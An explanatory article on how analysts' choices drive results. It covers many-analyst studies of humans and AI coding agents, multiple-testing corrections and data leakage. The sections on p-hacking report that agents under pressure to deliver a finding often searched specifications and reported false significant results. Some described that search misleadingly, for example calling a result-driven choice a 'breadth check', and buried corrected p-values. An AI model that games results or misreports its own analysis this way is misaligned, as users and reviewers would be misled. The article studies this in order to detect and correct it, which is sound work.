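Autocorrelation shows whether a price rise tends to be followed by another rise. The variance ratio compares how much prices vary over long and short intervals, since in a random walk the variance grows in proportion to time. The options multiply to give 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 specifications for a single hypothesis.

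The middle half of the teams' estimates ran from a fall in efficiency of 6.2% a year to a rise of 0.5%, and the highest estimate was a rise of 74,491% a year. The teams agreed much more closely on the change in clients' share of trading volume, which can be measured more directly from the data. The middle half of those estimates ran from a fall of 3.5% a year to a fall of 2.4%. Menkveld and colleagues call this kind of spread a nonstandard error, because the usual standard error covers uncertainty from sampling but not from the analyst's choices. They found that the participants underestimated it.

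Some of these options are riskier than they look, and a specification that is common among experts may still be a poor one. In an invented example, a measure alternates between 10 and 11 every day for a year. Its daily changes alternate between +10% and −9.1%, which average about +0.45%. Compounded over 250 trading days, that average becomes a rise of 211% a year, although the measure has no upward trend. A straight line fitted to the same values would be almost flat. When they studied efficiency, 58% of the human teams averaged percentage changes and 32% used daily data. Huang and colleagues link these two choices to extreme falls in the efficiency estimates and extreme rises in the client share estimates.

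### When one choice decides the answer

Most of the seven decisions usually matter little, but sometimes a single one determines the result. The clearest example comes from *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), which repeated the design of the finance study with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Both models have since been superseded. Each agent worked alone on ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. It explored the data, wrote its own code and reported on six questions. Only the question about market efficiency also appeared in the human study.

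One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found it rose by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both results can be correct, because the fund's price rose over the period. If a fund trades 100 million shares a day at $200 and later 70 million at $400, its share volume has fallen by 30% while its dollar volume has risen by 40%.

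The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

A less visible choice, whether to use the signed or absolute value of autocorrelation, reversed the typical result for market efficiency. Agents that used the signed value found a median change of −0.6% a year, and those that used the absolute value found +1.6%. If autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, for example, its signed value rises but its absolute value falls. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), a follow-up published in November, treats this as a disagreement between valid methods. But the signed value looks more like a mistake than an alternative, because the question was whether prices had moved closer to a random walk, and that depends on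 how far autocorrelation is from zero.

Other choices leave the estimate almost unchanged but change its uncertainty. If a policy applies to whole counties, 1,000 people in ten counties provide much less information about its effect than 1,000 people assigned individually, and the standard errors should reflect this. In the same follow-up, Gao and Xiao had agents re-examine ten published papers by running many alternative specifications. One paper had calculated its standard errors as if the treatment varied more locally than it did. When the agents recalculated them at the level where the treatment was assigned, the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.150. Across 176 alternative specifications, the estimated effect had the same direction as in the paper 95% of the time, but it was statistically significant only 3% of the time.

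After two AI reviewers commented on each report, 42% of the 150 agents changed a measure, but the spread of the estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports, after which nearly all the agents agreed on some questions. For the effect of trades on prices, for example, four of the five reports used the same measure, and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%.

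The five reports disagreed on how to measure volume. Seventy-eight of the 90 agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. It is hard to see what reasoning could have persuaded both groups to switch. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the examples, so agreement among agents that have read one another's work is weak evidence that the method is right.

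### Do agents use a narrower range of methods than people?

Running several agents gives a fair idea of how much the answer depends on the analyst if the agents vary as much as human teams, but not if they mostly share the same habits. Bertran and colleagues say that their agents reproduce the spread found in studies of human analysts, but both AI versions of the finance study found a narrower range of methods.

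Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they used the same data and hypotheses as the 164 human teams. They ran GPT-5.2, which has also been superseded, 158 times. The trading data were confidential, so, unlike the Claude agents, the model could not explore them before choosing a method. It received only a description and a few example rows, then wrote a program that ran on the researchers' computer. If the program crashed or produced incomplete results, the model could revise it.

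The table compares some of the choices made in the two studies. In its first and last rows, the entries for the human teams and GPT-5.2 cover the efficiency question, and those for the Claude agents cover all six questions.

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate change with a straight line | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Measure efficiency with the variance ratio | 63% | 71% | 13% | 100% |
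| Use daily data | 32% | 1% | 93% | 72% |

The straight line is the only choice that all three models share. The wording of the task alone is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-5.2 received the same instructions as the human teams, and most of those teams used a different method. Those instructions also included an example that describes a rise from 1 to 2 as a 100% increase, which suits percentage changes at least as well as a straight line. Gao and Xiao suspect that their own instructions encouraged straight lines by asking for an average change per year, but no human team did their version of the task, so this remains a guess.

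For the other two choices, the model and the set-up matter more than whether the analyst is a person or an AI. Sonnet and Opus had identical data and instructions, yet 87% of Sonnet agents measured efficiency with autocorrelation and no Opus agent did. The overall split among the 150 agents therefore depends on there being twice as many Sonnet agents as Opus agents. Most Claude agents used daily data, but GPT-5.2 almost never did. Huang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to compute its metrics month by month, as part of their technical instructions for handling large files, and this may fully explain the difference.

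Being able to see the data may also matter, because a model that never sees them has little chance of detecting extreme values. About a third of the human teams removed or limited extreme values when they studied efficiency, compared with 15% of the Claude agents and none of the GPT-5.2 runs.

Part of the narrowness also comes from the comparison itself. In his discussion slides on *AI "Errors"* (2026), James O'Donovan points out that repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to many different people. A better comparison would be the same person doing the analysis on different days. Huang and colleagues tried three other models and found similar habits, but all came from OpenAI. O'Donovan also notes that the study calls any departure from the human distribution an "AI error", although nobody knows the correct answers. With averaged percentage changes, the models' habit avoided a bias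 that affected many of the human teams. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a benevolent kind of error.

How the spread of AI analyses compares with that of human ones also depends on whether one measures variation in methods or in results. When Huang and colleagues matched every analysis to the nearest of their standard specifications, the AI estimates were less spread out than the human ones for all six hypotheses. In the estimates that the teams and models reported, the middle half of the AI results covered a narrower range than the middle half of the human results for only three of the six.

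The largest exception was the share of client trading done through market orders, which are orders to trade immediately at the best available price. A tenth of the GPT-5.2 runs estimated that this share grew by 120% a year or more, while nine in ten human teams estimated growth of 1% or less. The field that identifies these orders only became available in November 2009. Code that treated earlier months as having no market orders would produce an enormous increase, so the high estimates may come from a data error of the kind described in the previous section.

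These studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Runs of one model with one prompt tend to use a narrow set of methods, and the range widens when researchers mix models and instructions, as Bertran and colleagues did. Running the same model again is therefore a risky way to test a result. Gao and Xiao gave their original task to 35 Codex agents running GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. Somebody who used only Codex would have seen near-perfect agreement that trading volume had fallen, even though the question was as ambiguous as before.

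Using a second model helps, but it may miss important choices. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the re-examination of the ten published papers, it agreed with the original agents about whether an option was valid for 66% of the options both had listed. For one paper, the original agents adjusted every specification for differences in the groups' trends before the treatment, and the paper's conclusion held in 10% of those specifications. GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed this adjustment, and the conclusion held in 46% of its specifications.

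### How much of the disagreement comes from vague questions?

A simpler explanation for much of this disagreement is that the analysts were answering different questions. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the football study's data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and concluded that the main problem was an unclear research question, which the teams had interpreted in different ways. They found that the results varied only within a narrow range when the question was clear, the estimand was precisely defined and the reasoning about causes was explicit. Engzell later raised a similar objection to the immigration study.

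The trading-volume result fits this argument closely. The question "Did trading volume change?" can be read in two ways, and agents that read it the same way got nearly the same number. The instructions were much clearer about the quoted spread, which they defined as the gap between the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell and the highest at which anyone offers to buy. All 150 agents found that the spread had fallen, typically by about 6.2% a year, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 0.43 percentage points. Most of this small disagreement came from whether an agent used the spread itself or its logarithm.

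But defining the measure is not always enough. The instructions also described the realised spread, which is roughly the profit a trader makes by standing ready to buy and sell. The middle half of those estimates spanned 5.28 points, and the medians differed in size rather than sign, with some agents finding a small rise and others a large one. The instructions did not specify, among other things, whether a trade of 10,000 shares should count for more than a trade of ten. This choice of weighting explained only about 14% of the variation, so most of it must have come from other details. Vagueness about the measure explained almost all of the variation for volume, but much less of it for the realised spread.

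### What remains when the estimand is fixed

Bertran and colleagues tested agents with the estimand fixed in advance. They did this because analysts who report different quantities, such as an odds ratio and a difference in risk, may seem to disagree when they don't. Their agents analysed three datasets:

- **Football.** This was the red-card question, and the estimand was an adjusted difference in risk.
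- **Programming.** Do programmers take longer to finish tasks when they can use AI? The data came from a randomised trial, and the estimand was the ratio of average completion times (using geometric means), with comparisons made within each developer's own tasks.
- **Television news.** Do people who watch more television news show a closer match between the political label they give themselves and their views on policy? The data came from a long-running survey of American voters. The estimand was a standardised regression coefficient for the link between watching television news and a mismatch between label and views.

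Bertran and colleagues chose these datasets partly because the models were likely to know the published football results from their training data, but much less likely to know an answer to the other two questions. They combined the three datasets with four models and five personas, or sets of instructions that give an agent a particular attitude to the task, to produce 4,946 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an auditor, then read the complete record of each run, including the code and its output, to decide whether the analysis was valid.

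| Persona | Attitude the instructions gave the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | No expectation | 23% |
| Supportive | The hypothesis is probably true, but the analysis must be sound | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most favourable analysis that can be defended | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, with favourable evidence as the overriding goal | 57% |

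The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. It rejected analyses with invented results, the wrong estimand or no proper measure of uncertainty. Rejected runs were also much more likely to include a search through specifications or overstated conclusions. The rejection rate ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet may have done better work, or it may have been more lenient because it was judging its own analyses, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

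The auditor also did not reliably catch one kind of basic error. In just under 1% of runs, the agent's verdict contradicted the direction of its own estimate, for example when it declared a hypothesis supported although the effect went the other way. The researchers corrected these verdicts with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis.

The analyses that passed still disagreed substantially. For television news, the approved estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents had adjusted for different numbers of variables, used different types of regression, calculated standard errors differently and combined the election years in different ways. In the football data, some used linear regression and others logistic, and they dealt with the rarity of red cards differently.

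Agents given a strongly confirmation-seeking persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than those given a sceptical one. The difference was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. Auditing reduced the differences between personas but did not remove them.

The most extreme persona had been told to p-hack, so the gap of 66 points shows that agents often complied and that the auditor let some of the results through, not how far an ordinary user's opinion would change the result. The difference between the sceptical and supportive personas is a better guide to that, and it was modest.

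Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that opinion alone had a stronger effect. They gave Claude Code agents running Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and none to reach a particular result. On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on average. For immigration and support for welfare, the gap between the two sides was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views in Breznau and colleagues' study.

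Miao and colleagues' result may differ from Bertran and colleagues' because the agents did different amounts of searching. Miao and colleagues required each agent to fit 100 models in ten rounds and choose one to report. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results, and the gap grew as they decided what to try next. The agents' notes suggest how this happened. Two agents found similar negative links between immigration and support for welfare in a simple regression. The agent with anti-immigration views took this as evidence for its position, while the agent with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Adjusting for such differences is often sensible, but here the decision to do so followed the agent's belief.

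An AI reviewer passed 86% of these analyses, and the gaps described above come only from those that passed. In 31 of a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts saw no major error. However, the experts often disagreed with one another, and they judged a summary of each specification rather than the code, so they could have missed programming mistakes.

Miao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target quantity fixed in advance and found similar gaps between personas. Together with Bertran and colleagues' results, this shows that fixing the estimand does not make agents agree or stop a user's framing from influencing them. This only partly answers Auspurg and Brüderl, because an estimand can look precise and still leave part of the question open. The football agents had to report an *adjusted* difference in risk, but they chose the adjustments themselves. Comparing dark-skinned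 defenders with light-skinned defenders answers a different question from comparing all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned ones, since defenders may receive more red cards whatever their skin tone.

The programming trial is a better test of the objection. Random assignment made the two sets of tasks comparable on average, so the agents did not need to find the right confounders. They still chose different model structures and different ways to handle recorded times of zero. A clearer question would not have settled these disagreements about method.

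More detailed instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement as well. In another test with the football data, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the original human teams and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. The test covered only one method and one dataset, and the agreement does not show that the team had chosen well. Whoever writes the detailed instructions still needs to know how the answer will be used. A broker that charges a fee per share needs to know how many shares people trade, while an investor who wants to sell a large holding may care more about the dollar value traded.

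## Running many tests and reporting the significant one

An agent with hundreds of defensible specifications can also run them all and report the most striking result. With 20 independent tests and no real effect, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

An analyst who runs 20 independent tests on noise and reports only the smallest p-value will report about 0.048 on average, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. When there is no effect, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Twenty such values divide that range into 21 gaps of equal average length, and the smallest value marks the end of the first gap, so its average is 1/21.

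Tests on the same dataset usually overlap. For example, dropping two extreme values may barely change a regression. The risk therefore grows more slowly than the formula implies, but agents can run many tests. Miao and colleagues' agents each fitted 100 models before choosing one to report, and each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A person who spent ten minutes on each model would need two working days.

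### What corrections do, and what they need to know

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to count as significant. Multiplying every p-value by 20 and keeping the threshold at 0.05 has the same effect. The correction limits the chance of at least one false alarm to 5%, even if the tests are not independent, but it misses more real effects than an uncorrected threshold would.

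The **Benjamini-Hochberg correction** allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the results called significant. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The largest p-value that is at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so does every smaller one.

In an invented set of 20 tests, five have p-values below 0.05:

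| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni keeps only the first result, while Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the first three. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for leads that somebody will follow up, and Bonferroni suits cases where a single false claim would do serious harm.

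Corrections for multiple testing depend on the number of tests run. Suppose an agent runs 20 tests but reports only the result with p = 0.004 and mentions only five tests. A Bonferroni correction for five tests gives an adjusted p-value of 0.02, which is significant at the 0.05 level, but correcting for all 20 gives 0.08, which is not. A reader who sees only the report cannot tell that 0.08 is the correct figure.

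Users can unintentionally underreport how many tests they ran. A new session normally starts with no memory of earlier ones, so if someone runs an agent on Monday, finds the results dull and tries again on Tuesday, the second report will include only Tuesday's tests. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes one solution, which is to let agents search freely but log every attempt, then evaluate the result on data not used in the search.

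### When each test depends on the one before

Even a complete list of tests is not enough if the results of early tests determine the later ones. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) showed that repeatedly using one dataset in this way leads to overfitting, even when each step looks sound. An overfitted analysis captures chance features of its dataset.

In an invented example, a file contains an outcome and 25 other columns, all independent noise on the same scale. An agent checks whether each column rises or falls with the outcome, reverses the ones that fall, adds all 25 into a single score, and tests whether the score is related to the outcome. Researchers often build an index in much this way. But the reversals make all 25 chance relationships point in the same direction. Each is about 0.8 standard errors from zero on average, and together they put the score's relationship with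 the outcome about 0.8 × √25 = 4 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.00006.

A Bonferroni correction for the 26 tests the agent ran raises the p-value to about 0.002, which is still highly significant but wrong. The correction fails because the last test was one of about 17 million the agent could have constructed (2²⁴, since reversing every column gives the same test), and the data determined which one it ran.

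Holding back some data to test a model does not help if the analyst keeps consulting those data while building it. In a demonstration by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst used both the main data and the held-out data to select variables from pure noise. The resulting model was right about 63% of the time on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

Agents routinely work in this adaptive way. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents running GPT-6-Luna the data from a well-known 1994 study of whether a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage had affected employment in fast-food restaurants. The agents worked on almost 3,000 random subsamples of the restaurants, and their task was to find the most statistically compelling result they could justify. About 98% of the agents ran an exploratory analysis before writing any script.

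The agents could measure employment in several ways, such as total headcount or full-time equivalents with or without managers. They chose each measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it didn't. But 39% chose full-time equivalents without managers even when another measure would have given a smaller p-value, so significance was not their only consideration. An AI reviewer judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. Those analyses probably were sound individually, but a reviewer who sees only one cannot tell whether the agent would still have chosen it if the result had been less significant.

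### What agents report when there is nothing to find

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes a simple test of this from 2026. He generated random data for 100 simulated people, covering five demographic characteristics and six behavioural measures, and asked Claude Code (model version not stated) whether the file contained any interesting patterns.

Claude reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). It charted the result and suggested that a slight rise among postgraduates might reflect their flexible schedules. When Kucharski remarked that it had compared a lot of things, Claude multiplied the p-value by 25, roughly the number of tests it had run, got 0.475, and withdrew the finding.

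He then started a new session with the same question. Claude found that women reported twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001), perhaps because they counted more things as leisure. It also reported that more screen time was associated with fewer daily steps among young adults but more steps among people over 70, and suggested that public health messages might be missing this. If the four age groups were about equal in size, the correlation of −0.26 among young adults would have a p-value of about 0.2, which is not significant even without a correction for multiple testing.

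The correction that Kucharski's question prompted in the first session would have left the finding about women significant, because its p-value multiplied by 25 is still only 0.0025. The uncorrected p-value is so small that it would be unlikely to appear by chance even if the agent had tested all 55 pairs of columns in the file. Kucharski may have been unlucky, or the agent may have used a test that did not suit the data or tried more comparisons than it reported. In the first session, the agent had described a result with p = 0.019 as the strongest in the file, so it had apparently never made the comparison that it listed first in the second session.

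These were two sessions with an open question. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with specific questions. They gave two agents the data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. Each of the eight prompts combined one of two ways of framing the research with one of four levels of pressure for a significant result. They ran every combination of paper, agent and prompt ten times, for a total of 640 sessions.

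*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that AI agents gave stable estimates by default. When a prompt asked directly for a significant result, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. Some instructions still led them to search through specifications and report inflated effects. The inflation was greater for research designs that left more analytic choices open.

A user can get a false finding without asking for anything improper. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from a fictional employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of whom were randomly assigned to the programme. The datasets included nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers told the agent that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and instructed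 it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

| Model | Datasets in which the reported finding had p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The false alarm rate should be about 5%. Testing all 18 outcomes once would produce at least one false alarm about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent, and less often if they were correlated. The GPT models must therefore have tried more analyses than these, for example on subgroups or with different sets of adjustments. Gunsilius and colleagues built 102 datasets from three published studies, shuffling the real treatment or adding an imaginary one so that there was no effect to find. With a nearly identical prompt, GPT-6-Luna also reported a significant finding in 97% of these datasets.

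These results look much worse than Asher and colleagues', although they come from newer models. The most likely reason is that the task allowed more freedom. Asher and colleagues' agents had a particular effect to estimate, whereas the agents in the employment study could choose the outcome, follow-up date, participants and regression details. They also had to deliver a finding, and reporting that nothing was convincing may not have seemed to fit the request.

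An agent's results also depend on the kind of pressure it is under. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' experiment, in which agents assigned opposing beliefs about immigration reached opposing results. With Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original experiment, 59% of the analyses that passed review were significant in the direction of the agent's assigned belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none were. The newer models seem harder to sway with an assigned belief, but GPT-6-Luna reported a false finding in 97 of 99 datasets when asked to find something compelling.

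People also select significant results. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles published between 2010 and 2024. Of those that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts, and over 90% highlighted a significant one. Many of those effects may be real, and journals may reject null results that authors were willing to publish, so these figures are not comparable with the agents' false-alarm rates. But anyone used to reading such articles is unlikely to be suspicious when an agent keeps reporting significant findings.

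### Can agents correct for their own searching?

Agents often correct for multiple testing without being asked. In the employment simulation, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so for nearly all of their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna for 58%. The first three models typically reported running more than 300 tests. However, the p-value they returned for each finding was never the corrected one. The opening of the written report gave the corrected value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the model, so a user who read just the opening would often have seen no concrete reason for doubt.

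The counts are also a poor basis for correcting p-values. On the full minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol reported a p-value of 0.027, said it had tried 26 specifications, and corrected this to 0.70. But its count ranged from 12 to 1,252 across 200 other runs on data with the treatment shuffled. As in the example with 25 columns, a valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had been different, and that list has to be fixed in advance. Gunsilius and colleagues found 129 such analyses in their reruns. With a list that long, a Bonferroni correction would raise almost any p-value above 0.05, including those of many real effects.

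Agents' descriptions of their own searches can also mislead. In another test, GPT-6-Luna looked for a link between immigration and support for welfare. It ran the same regression on six survey questions and chose the question about help for the unemployed because that one had "the clearest negative estimate". Yet in its log it called the search a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

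Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that does not rely on the agent's count or its explanation. It uses the fact that anyone can reset an agent and run it again:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's chosen test on each.
2. Sort them into a favourable group, where the p-value is at least as small as the original one, and an unfavourable group with the rest.
3. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh agents with the original prompt, and record how often they choose the same analysis.

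If the fresh agents choose it equally often in both groups, the choice did not depend on the result and the p-value can stand. If they choose it more often in the favourable group, the p-value has to rise. Let *p* be the original p-value, *a*₁ the share of agents that choose the same analysis in the favourable group, and *a*₀ the share in the unfavourable group. Then

corrected p-value = *p* × *a*₁ ÷ [*p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀]

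In the immigration test, the original *p*-value was 0.0123, and the agents chose the same analysis in 15.8% of the favourable subsamples and 6.4% of the others. The corrected *p*-value was 0.030, so the result remained significant even though the search had exaggerated the evidence. For GPT-6.1-Sol's minimum-wage result, the method raised the *p*-value from 0.027 to 0.053, far below the 0.70 given by the agent's own correction.

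Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed almost no such selection on the minimum-wage data. It looked at about 30 results and declined to lead with the most significant one, on the grounds that this "would overstate the evidence". But the same model reported false findings in 74% of the employment datasets, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

In the employment simulation, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%. This took 640 extra runs per dataset, which would cost about $1,000 at the price of Miao and colleagues' analyses. The correction also misses real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a programme that raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test with 240 extra runs detected it 49.5% of the time. The method assumes that the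 agent analysed the data correctly and described its analysis accurately, and that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data. It therefore cannot correct for a user who keeps rewording the prompt until the agent reports something interesting.

### Formulaic papers from a public health survey

Multiple testing can also go unrecorded across a whole literature, when many people each test a different pair of variables in the same dataset and publish the significant associations. Suchak and colleagues (2025) documented a likely case in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, published in *PLOS Biology*. They searched for papers that linked a single factor to a single medical condition using data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large public survey of Americans' health.

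Suchak and colleagues found 341 such papers. An average of four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, but 190 had appeared in 2024 by early October. Some papers analysed only certain survey years or groups of people without a clear reason, which can be a sign that the researchers tried several subsets. Suchak and colleagues also took 28 papers that linked some factor to depression and applied a false-discovery correction to their results as a set. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant.

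The other 15 may include real effects, because a correction removes some of those too. Some of the 13 that survived may still be false, because the correction could count only published associations and would have been stricter with a complete list of the tests that people had run. A surviving association may also be due to a confounder, which no correction for multiple testing can detect.

Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools contributed to the increase, and the timing gives some support, but they did not establish how any particular paper was written or analysed. The increase began in 2022, when 33 papers appeared, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Part of the growth could also come from software that automatically downloads and prepares the survey's data, or from paper mills, which are businesses that produce papers and sell authorship of them. The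 search ended in October 2024, before agents that write and run their own code came into wide use, so the study provides little evidence about how much those agents have since added to the growth.

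## Predictive models whose test scores are too good

The analyses described so far mostly estimate a relationship, such as the link between skin tone and red cards. Many users instead want predictions, such as which customers will cancel next month. Anyone can score a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, which makes prediction look easier to delegate. But the score means little if information about the answers went into the model, which can happen by accident.

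To prevent this, analysts usually divide the data into three parts. The model learns from the **training data**. The analyst compares several versions of the model on the **validation data** and picks one, then scores it once on the **test data**, which played no part in building or choosing it. When there are too few cases to divide three ways, analysts often use **cross-validation**. They divide the cases into, say, five groups, train the model on four and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been used once for scoring, then average the five scores.

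**Data leakage** occurs when a model is developed using information that comes from the test data or would not be available in real use. The test score then overstates how well the model will predict new cases. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued 294 papers in 17 fields with documented leakage. They did so before AI agents were in wide use, so agents did not create the problem. According to the same paper, the remedy for one common form of leakage is well known, but researchers rarely apply it in the code they publish.

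### Information recorded too late

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, when patients arrive, which of them will die during their stay. Its old records list every diagnosis, including some that staff added days later, after a patient's condition had worsened. A diagnosis of cardiac arrest might be an excellent predictor in the old records, but it won't be available when the hospital makes a prediction for a new patient whose heart stops three days later.

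Holding back test data does not reveal this mistake, because the test records contain the late diagnoses too. The model scores well on historical data and then fails when the hospital starts using it. To avoid this, somebody has to know when staff entered each value. Some hospital records mark whether a condition was present on admission. When they don't, the analyst may have to ask the people who keep the records.

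*LeakBench* (2026) tested whether agents that build clinical models avoid such variables. All four language models tested, which run on local computers, chose leaking variables, whether the prompt was neutral or emphasized accuracy. The agents passed between 67% and 83% of the individual checks on their work but often failed the decisive one, so a high average was poor evidence that the clinical model would work. Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, made the same mistake with real data from several hospitals. Today's best models are much stronger and may do better, but no model can tell when a value was entered if that information is in neither the file nor its documentation.

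### Choosing predictors before splitting the data

Leakage can also occur when every column is legitimate. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard example in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Their simulated data contain 50 cases, split equally between two classes, and 5,000 predictors that are pure noise, so any model's true error rate is 50%. An analyst picks the 100 predictors most strongly correlated with the class across all 50 cases, then uses cross-validation to test a model built from them. The estimated error rate is about 3%.

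The mistake is in the order of the steps:

| Step | Wrong order | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the best 100 predictors using all 50 cases | Divide the 50 cases into five groups of ten |
| 2 | Divide the 50 cases into five groups of ten | Set one group aside and choose the best 100 predictors using the other 40 cases |
| 3 | Set one group aside and train the model on the other 40 cases | Train the model on the same 40 cases |
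| 4 | Score the model on the ten cases set aside | Score the model on the ten cases set aside |
| 5 | Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other groups | Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other groups |
| Estimated error | About 3% | About 50% |
| True error | 50% | 50% |

Among 5,000 noise predictors, about 100 (2%) will have a p-value below 0.02 by chance. With 50 cases, this means each of the chosen predictors has a correlation of roughly 0.33 or more with the class, positive or negative. These correlations are accidental, but the analyst found them using all 50 cases, including the ten that each round of cross-validation later sets aside. Each predictor separates the classes only weakly, but 100 together separate them almost perfectly, much like the score built from 25 columns of noise in the previous section.

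In the correct order, the predictors are chosen again in each round, so the set of 100 may differ between rounds. They still correlate with the class in the 40 cases used to choose them, but any correlation in the other ten is due to chance. Cross-validation then tests the whole procedure, including the choice of predictors.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and other applied researchers, recommends as a general rule dividing the cases before learning anything from them, including how to fill in missing values, rescale variables and set the threshold for a positive prediction. The guide also suggests shuffling the outcomes and rerunning everything as a check. If the analysis learned from the cases before dividing them, the estimated error would still be close to 3%, even though shuffling leaves no real pattern to find. The check does not detect a late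 diagnosis, because shuffling also breaks the link between the diagnosis and the outcome.

Creating artificial cases before the split has a similar effect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 customers cancelled. To give the model more examples, an agent creates 900 artificial cancellers by blending the records of real ones who resemble each other, so that both groups have 950 members. If it splits the data afterwards, about 95% of the cancellers in the test data will be artificial, and many will be blends of customers in the training data. The model's test score is then inflated because it is recognising near-copies of cases it learned from. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* cites two demonstrations of this, one by Vandewiele and colleagues using data on births and one by Kabane using data on credit-card fraud.

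### Related cases in the training and test data

Real cases can also be too similar to each other. If a hospital has ten scans of each patient and an agent splits the scans at random, most patients will have scans in both the training and the test data. The model can then score well by recognising patients rather than disease.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured this effect with methods for detecting false answers from language models. The test questions included several about each person. Scores are AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one subset of answers from a Mistral model, a neural network scored 0.867 and a rival method 0.846 when the questions were split at random. When all the questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split, the neural network fell to 0.681 and the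 rival only to 0.824. The leak had inflated both scores, but it inflated the neural network's so much more that the worse method scored higher.

With data collected over time, neighbouring dates can cause the same problem. If a model predicts returns over the next 20 days, a prediction made on day 1 covers days 1 to 20 and one made on day 6 covers days 6 to 25, so the two outcomes share 15 days. Splitting the dates at random will often put one of these outcomes in the training data and the other in the test data.

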